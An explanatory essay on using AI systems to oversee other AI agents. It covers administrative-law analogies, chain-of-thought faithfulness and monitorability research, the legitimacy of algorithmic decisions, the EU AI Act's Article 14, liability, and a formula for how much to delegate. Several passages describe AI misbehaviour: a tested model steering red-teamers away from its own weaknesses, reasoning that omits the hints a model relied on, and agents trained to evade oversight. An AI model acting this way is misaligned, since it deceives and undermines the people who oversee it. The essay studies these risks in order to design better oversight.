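Caputo applies these ideas to three decisions. The first is where to set the threshold at which a model needs a comprehensive risk evaluation. An AI system could do the research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. Dividing the task can reconcile this with his suggestion that people should design critical risk thresholds themselves. For example, people could decide that no model may give a novice substantial help in making a pathogen, and an AI system could then work out which test scores would indicate such help.

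Companies also have to decide where to focus their limited red-teaming resources. AI may be better than people at combining large amounts of data about possible risks, and less influenced by old assumptions about where those risks lie. Caputo would require the AI to explain its allocation and get human approval for very large shifts. The threshold for approval should apply to the total change over several months, since small shifts can add up to a large one. The model under test should have no part in the allocation, because it could direct testers away from its own weaknesses.

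Finally, AI companies must decide how much computing power each user gets. Some chatbots already have "routers" that send a question to a larger or smaller model. Caputo thinks access to computing power might one day be essential to modern life, in which case people might need enforceable rights to it, like the procedural rights of welfare recipients. A user doesn't need a hearing when a smaller model answers one question, but someone who loses access to a tool they need for work has a complaint much like that of a suspended Uber driver.

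### Where the analogy fails

Caputo presents his analysis as preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many problems of AI governance. One difference is that agencies consist of people, whom Congress can question under oath, the president can often dismiss, and courts can sometimes hold liable. Officials who expect to answer for a decision have reason to be careful. A model has no career or savings to lose, so the duties have to fall on the company or authority that uses it.

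Judges are also independent of the agencies they review, because they are appointed separately and have no stake in an agency's success. One AI model may not be independent of another, because even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. An AI conducting hard look review therefore needs evidence from outside the first model's record.

Following the doctrines also takes time. Notice and comment usually lasts months, while the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has to decide before the agent can continue. A company can consult people about the classifier's rules but not about each command, so the doctrines suit rules, thresholds and reviews better than individual approvals.

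### Whether models are easier to inspect than officials

Caputo replies that people may come to understand AI systems' reasons for acting better than they understand each other's. The trade-off between expertise and control in agencies has hardly changed because human psychology hasn't changed much either. He argues that AI could improve this trade-off because people can monitor a model's written reasoning and study its internal workings. He thinks these techniques could even provide a stronger guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies can.

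Written reasoning can only do this if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) says that the written steps must influence the conclusion and leave out nothing important. It gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the written reasoning reports "no obstacles ahead", engineers will look for the wrong fault.

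Researchers often test whether written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem, according to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). But a model may keep writing long after it has settled on an answer. An AI overseer's stated reasons may therefore reveal less about how it reached its decision when the approval was easy than when it was hard.

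The newest models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra this way. The model can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning remains legible and informative. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, which suggests to Davies and Bearman that concern for reputation may not be enough to preserve this kind of oversight.

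Tools that read a model's internal activity might compensate, but the evidence is mixed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviour from models' answers to real prompts and looked for its causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in only 1 of 30. They then asked an AI agent to predict whether such edits would change a model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of three tools for reading internal activity than with the transcript alone. Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained the odd behaviour into the model.

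The renaming experiment nevertheless supports part of Caputo's reply. A developer can rerun a model's decision 30 times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human official. A complete investigation by Karvonen and colleagues, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2. If an overseer's stated reason for blocking a deletion is that there was no backup, a reviewer can add a backup to the record and rerun the case. If the overseer still blocks the deletion, the missing backup was probably not the deciding reason.

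Models are already easier to test than officials, but their stated reasons are not clearly more reliable. Officials rationalise too, and courts that demand reasons do not expect a perfect account of anyone's thoughts. Reasons are useful because other people can compare them with the evidence. For outsiders to check an AI overseer's reasons, the operator must keep the exact model and everything it read, and let them rerun cases.

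### The objection from legitimacy

People might deny that an AI system has authority over them even if it gave true reasons, followed every procedure and decided correctly. The philosopher John Danaher developed this objection in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He defines algocracy as a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. An algocracy can still have human officials who follow recommendations they cannot assess.

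His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate procedures for public decisions must allow people to understand them and take part.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both understanding and participation.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Legitimacy here is what gives an authority the right to impose a decision by force. For Danaher, it depends both on good results and on how the authority reaches them. Suppose a tax office uses an algorithm to choose whom to investigate. Even if citizens know that the system picks likely tax evaders and misses few, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not see every line of code. *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* similarly argues that theorists often confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness or efficiency, when the question is why those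 in control are entitled to decide.

Danaher thinks these systems can improve results and may reduce human bias, so he does not conclude that governments should ban them. But he doubts the usual remedies. Human reviewers may not understand the system, and if only experts do, power passes to the experts. Citizens could use AI assistants to understand official algorithms, but most would depend on someone else to build the assistant. In chess, he notes, the people who understood the game best did not form the best teams with computers, because they second-guessed the computer too often. A citizen with a very good assistant might likewise follow its advice without understanding more.

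Other philosophers think the argument is too strong. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) contends that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights. Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, treats legitimacy as a matter of degree. If people cannot understand a decision, that is a reason to think it less legitimate, and the government has to justify using the system. This weaker claim is easier to accept, since most people accept a central bank's authority even though few understand how it sets interest rates.

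Chomanski is stricter about what counts as understanding. He imagines a town that must consult its residents before changing a law and holds the meeting somewhere reachable only by helicopter, so few of the residents allowed to attend can get there. Publishing the technical details of a welfare algorithm is similar if understanding them takes years of training, especially since the people the algorithm affects most are often the least able to afford that training.

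The objection is weak against a company that checks its own coding agent, because users can switch to manual approval or another product. It is much stronger when a regulator's AI decides whether a company may sell a model, or when an agency's AI stops a family's benefits. An authority could answer it by having accountable people publicly set the rule and the acceptable error rate. The authority would also have to pay for independent experts chosen by the people affected, and tell each person which facts decided their case so that they could dispute them. As Robodebt showed, the body that hears appeals would also need the power to change the rule.

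Citizens would still depend on experts, as Danaher could object, but they could choose their experts, hear rival ones and dismiss them. If the experts cannot establish which facts decide the cases, the authority should use a simpler system or leave the decision to people.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act deals with delegation mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that "natural persons", meaning human beings, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this work must be able to:

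- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which will now apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

An AI overseer cannot satisfy Article 14 alone, because it is not a natural person. The article requires that people be able to oversee the system, through measures proportionate to its risks and autonomy, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Suppliers may build some of these measures into the system, and an AI overseer could be one of them. If an AI agent screens 5,000 job applications a day, for example, the overseer could flag unusual patterns of rejection for a person who can reverse decisions and stop the agent.

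That person must have a way to notice problems besides reading the automated overseer's alerts. Otherwise, if the overseer misses a pattern of discrimination, the person will miss it too, and the oversight is hardly effective. Requiring the person to remain aware of automation bias is also weak protection, since training does not remove the bias.

The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The Platform Work Directive likewise requires that a person, not software, make any decision to dismiss a worker.

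It is still unclear how much of the oversight work an AI may do under Article 14. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, note that the technical standard on human oversight was still a draft in early 2026 and that the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. They also warn that training can teach an agent to evade oversight. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. An AI overseer may therefore be most useful for keeping a reliable record of an agent's behaviour.

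### Who answers when an overseer fails

A company cannot usually avoid responsibility by blaming its AI. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities for suspected fraud. The authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for the consequences. By the same reasoning, a company that lets an AI overseer approve its agent's decisions is responsible for those approvals.

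In practice, the responsibility is less strict, because regulators are often more lenient with organisations that followed official guidance, and most of the AI Act's duties for companies that use AI require care rather than results. One exception, according to Reed and colleagues, is the duty to suspend a high-risk system when there is reason to think it may be causing risks. A warning from an AI overseer may well be such a reason, even if nobody reads it. A company in Knight Capital's position, whose staff ignored 97 e-mails, could then be in breach from the first warning.

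Someone who sues for compensation may find it harder to win. Legal responsibility for a machine that fails generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and what precautions the company took. For example, an employer might use a recruitment agent from one supplier and an overseer from another, and neither system detects that the agent is rejecting older applicants.

| Who might answer | On what basis | What could limit their responsibility |
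|---|---|---|
| The employer | It chose to use the agent and must monitor it | It followed official guidance and could not have known of the fault |
| The agent's supplier | It had to design the agent so that people can oversee it | The employer ignored its instructions |
| The overseer's supplier | Its contract with the employer | The contract excludes unexpected failures |
| The employee assigned to oversee | The employer's internal rules | The employee lacked the information or authority to act |

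The agent's supplier knows the agent's weaknesses and the employer knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Reed and colleagues therefore want regulation to cover suppliers as well. They cite UK financial rules that require a firm to ensure its contractors disclose problems and give auditors and the regulator access. An employer could demand the same disclosure and access from the overseer's supplier, including the overseer's measured miss rate and prompt notice of any change to its model.

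UK financial regulation also makes named senior managers personally responsible for results in their area, so there is again a person who can be fined or lose a job. But this is fair only if the manager can get the automated overseer's error rates and stop the system. Otherwise the manager is in the same position as the bank staff who had to explain loan decisions that software had made.

### Computing how much to delegate

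Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, tries to calculate how much work to delegate. His Minimum Sufficient Oversight principle is to use the least oversight that still meets a set quality target. It depends on the difference between raw competence, which is how often a system is right before anyone corrects it, and delivered quality, which is how often the result is right afterwards. If reviewers check everything:

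**Delivered quality = raw competence + (1 − raw competence) × share of errors that reviewers catch**

Suppose a coding agent is right 55% of the time and reviewers catch 65% of its errors. If they check all of its work, delivered quality is 55% + 45% × 65%, or about 84%. To reach a target of 80%, they must check at least about 85% of the work. A target of 90% is out of reach, so under the principle the company should not delegate the task unless it finds a better agent, better reviewers or an easier task.

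The formula also explains what Azevedo calls masking, in which corrections hide how weak a system is. An agent that is right two-thirds of the time appears to be right 90% of the time if reviewers catch 70% of its errors. A manager who sees only the 90% figure may let the agent work without review, which would raise the error rate from 10% to 33%. In Azevedo's simulations, a policy based only on corrected results granted 36% too much authority. He recommends recording results before and after correction, and basing an agent's authority on the uncorrected results.

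With auto mode, for example, a company should count the dangerous commands an agent issues as well as those that run. If the classifier blocks nearly all of them, the damage will be small however often the agent issues them. But the classifier's count omits the dangerous commands it misses, so the company must also check a random sample of the agent's commands to measure the agent's raw competence.

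Azevedo also estimates how long a system can run before people must step in. In a reconstructed software project, the best achievable quality was 86% and the target was 75%, a margin of 11 points. The complexity of the work reduced this margin by 4.6 points, leaving 6.4. If quality declines by 1.2 points per period, the remaining margin lasts about 5.3 periods. The simulations overestimated absolute times by about 20%, so a careful company would step in earlier.

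The rule for dividing work among tasks is less convincing. Before any caps are applied, delegation is proportional to *s* × √(*s*(1 − *s*)), where *s* is the system's raw competence at a task.

| Raw competence at the task | Delegated work, relative to the maximum |
|---|---|
| 50% | 77% |
| 75% | 100% |
| 95% | 64% |
| 99% | 30% |

Less than a third as much work would be delegated for a task the system almost always gets right as for one it gets wrong a quarter of the time. Azevedo explains that review rarely finds errors in very reliable work. That is a good reason to review such work less, but not to delegate less of it.

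He tested the principle mainly in simulations that share its assumptions that agents do not adapt to their reviewers and that each result is simply right or wrong. Under that scoring, a deleted customer database counts the same as a misspelled file name, and an agent could meet a 95% target while deleting a database in one task out of twenty. People have to set the target and decide which errors are unacceptable even when the agent meets it.
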